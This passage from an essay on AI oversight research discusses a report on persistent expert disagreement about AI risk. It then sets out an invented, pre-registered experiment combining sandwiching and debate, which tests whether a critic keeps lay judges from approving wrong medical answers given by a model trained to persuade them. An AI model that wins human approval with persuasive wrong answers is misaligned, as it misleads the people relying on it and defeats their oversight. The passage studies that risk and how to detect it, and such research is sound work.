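In 2023 the institute tried a more intensive approach with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, half of them concerned and half sceptical. They spent eight weeks discussing it and looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute's report, shows that their forecasts changed little. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Resolving one of the best questions they found would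 be expected to close only about one percentage point of the remaining 20-point gap.

This should temper hopes for registered predictions about oversight, since even people paid to look for cruxes may not find one that resolves soon. The participants did learn that much of their disagreement was about the timing and kind of harm. When asked about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%.

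### An example of a registration for both camps

The following registration is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It combines sandwiching with debate to test whether a critic can protect lay people from a model that has learned to persuade them.

The organisers choose three sizes of one model family, register the exact versions, and run the experiment once. They train two copies of each size to answer medical questions in ways that win lay people's approval. One copy faces a critic that is rewarded when that copy's answers are rejected, and the other has no critic. Doctors who took no part in the training then sort each copy's answers to new questions into right and wrong. A new group of 300 adults without clinical training judges 150 right and 150 wrong answers from each copy. They also see the critic's objections if the copy had a critic.

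The method passes if people using the critic approve at most 10% of the largest model's wrong answers and at least 80% of its right ones. The second condition prevents the method from passing when people simply reject everything. The approval rate for wrong answers must also be no more than five percentage points higher than it was for the smallest model. The method fails if people using the critic approve more than 20% of the largest model's wrong answers. Any other result is inconclusive. The test is void if people without a critic approve fewer than 40% of the largest model's wrong answers, because those answers would then be too easy to catch.

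**The probabilities and conclusions.** A theorist starts with a 10% chance that debate can supervise superhuman systems, and an empiricist starts with 50%. Each registers how likely each result is, provided the test is valid, and what they will believe afterwards:

| Result | Theorist's forecast | Theorist's new estimate | Empiricist's forecast | Empiricist's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds up | 34% | 21% | 50% | 80% |
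| Inconclusive | 29% | 7% | 22% | 32% |
| Breaks down | 37% | 3% | 28% | 11% |

Anyone can check these commitments for consistency by multiplying each new estimate by the chance of that result and adding them up. The total should equal the starting estimate, and it does for both the theorist (10%) and the empiricist (50%). A theorist who planned to drop to 3% after a failure but stay at 10% after a success would fail this check, and this is the kind of inconsistency Carlsmith complains about.

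The test could bring the two forecasters' estimates closer together or push them further apart. If the method failed, the gap between them would shrink from 40 percentage points to 8. If it worked, the gap would grow to 59, even though the theorist's estimate would have doubled. They could narrow the gap by registering new forecasts and then repeating the test with a larger difference in ability between the model and its judges.
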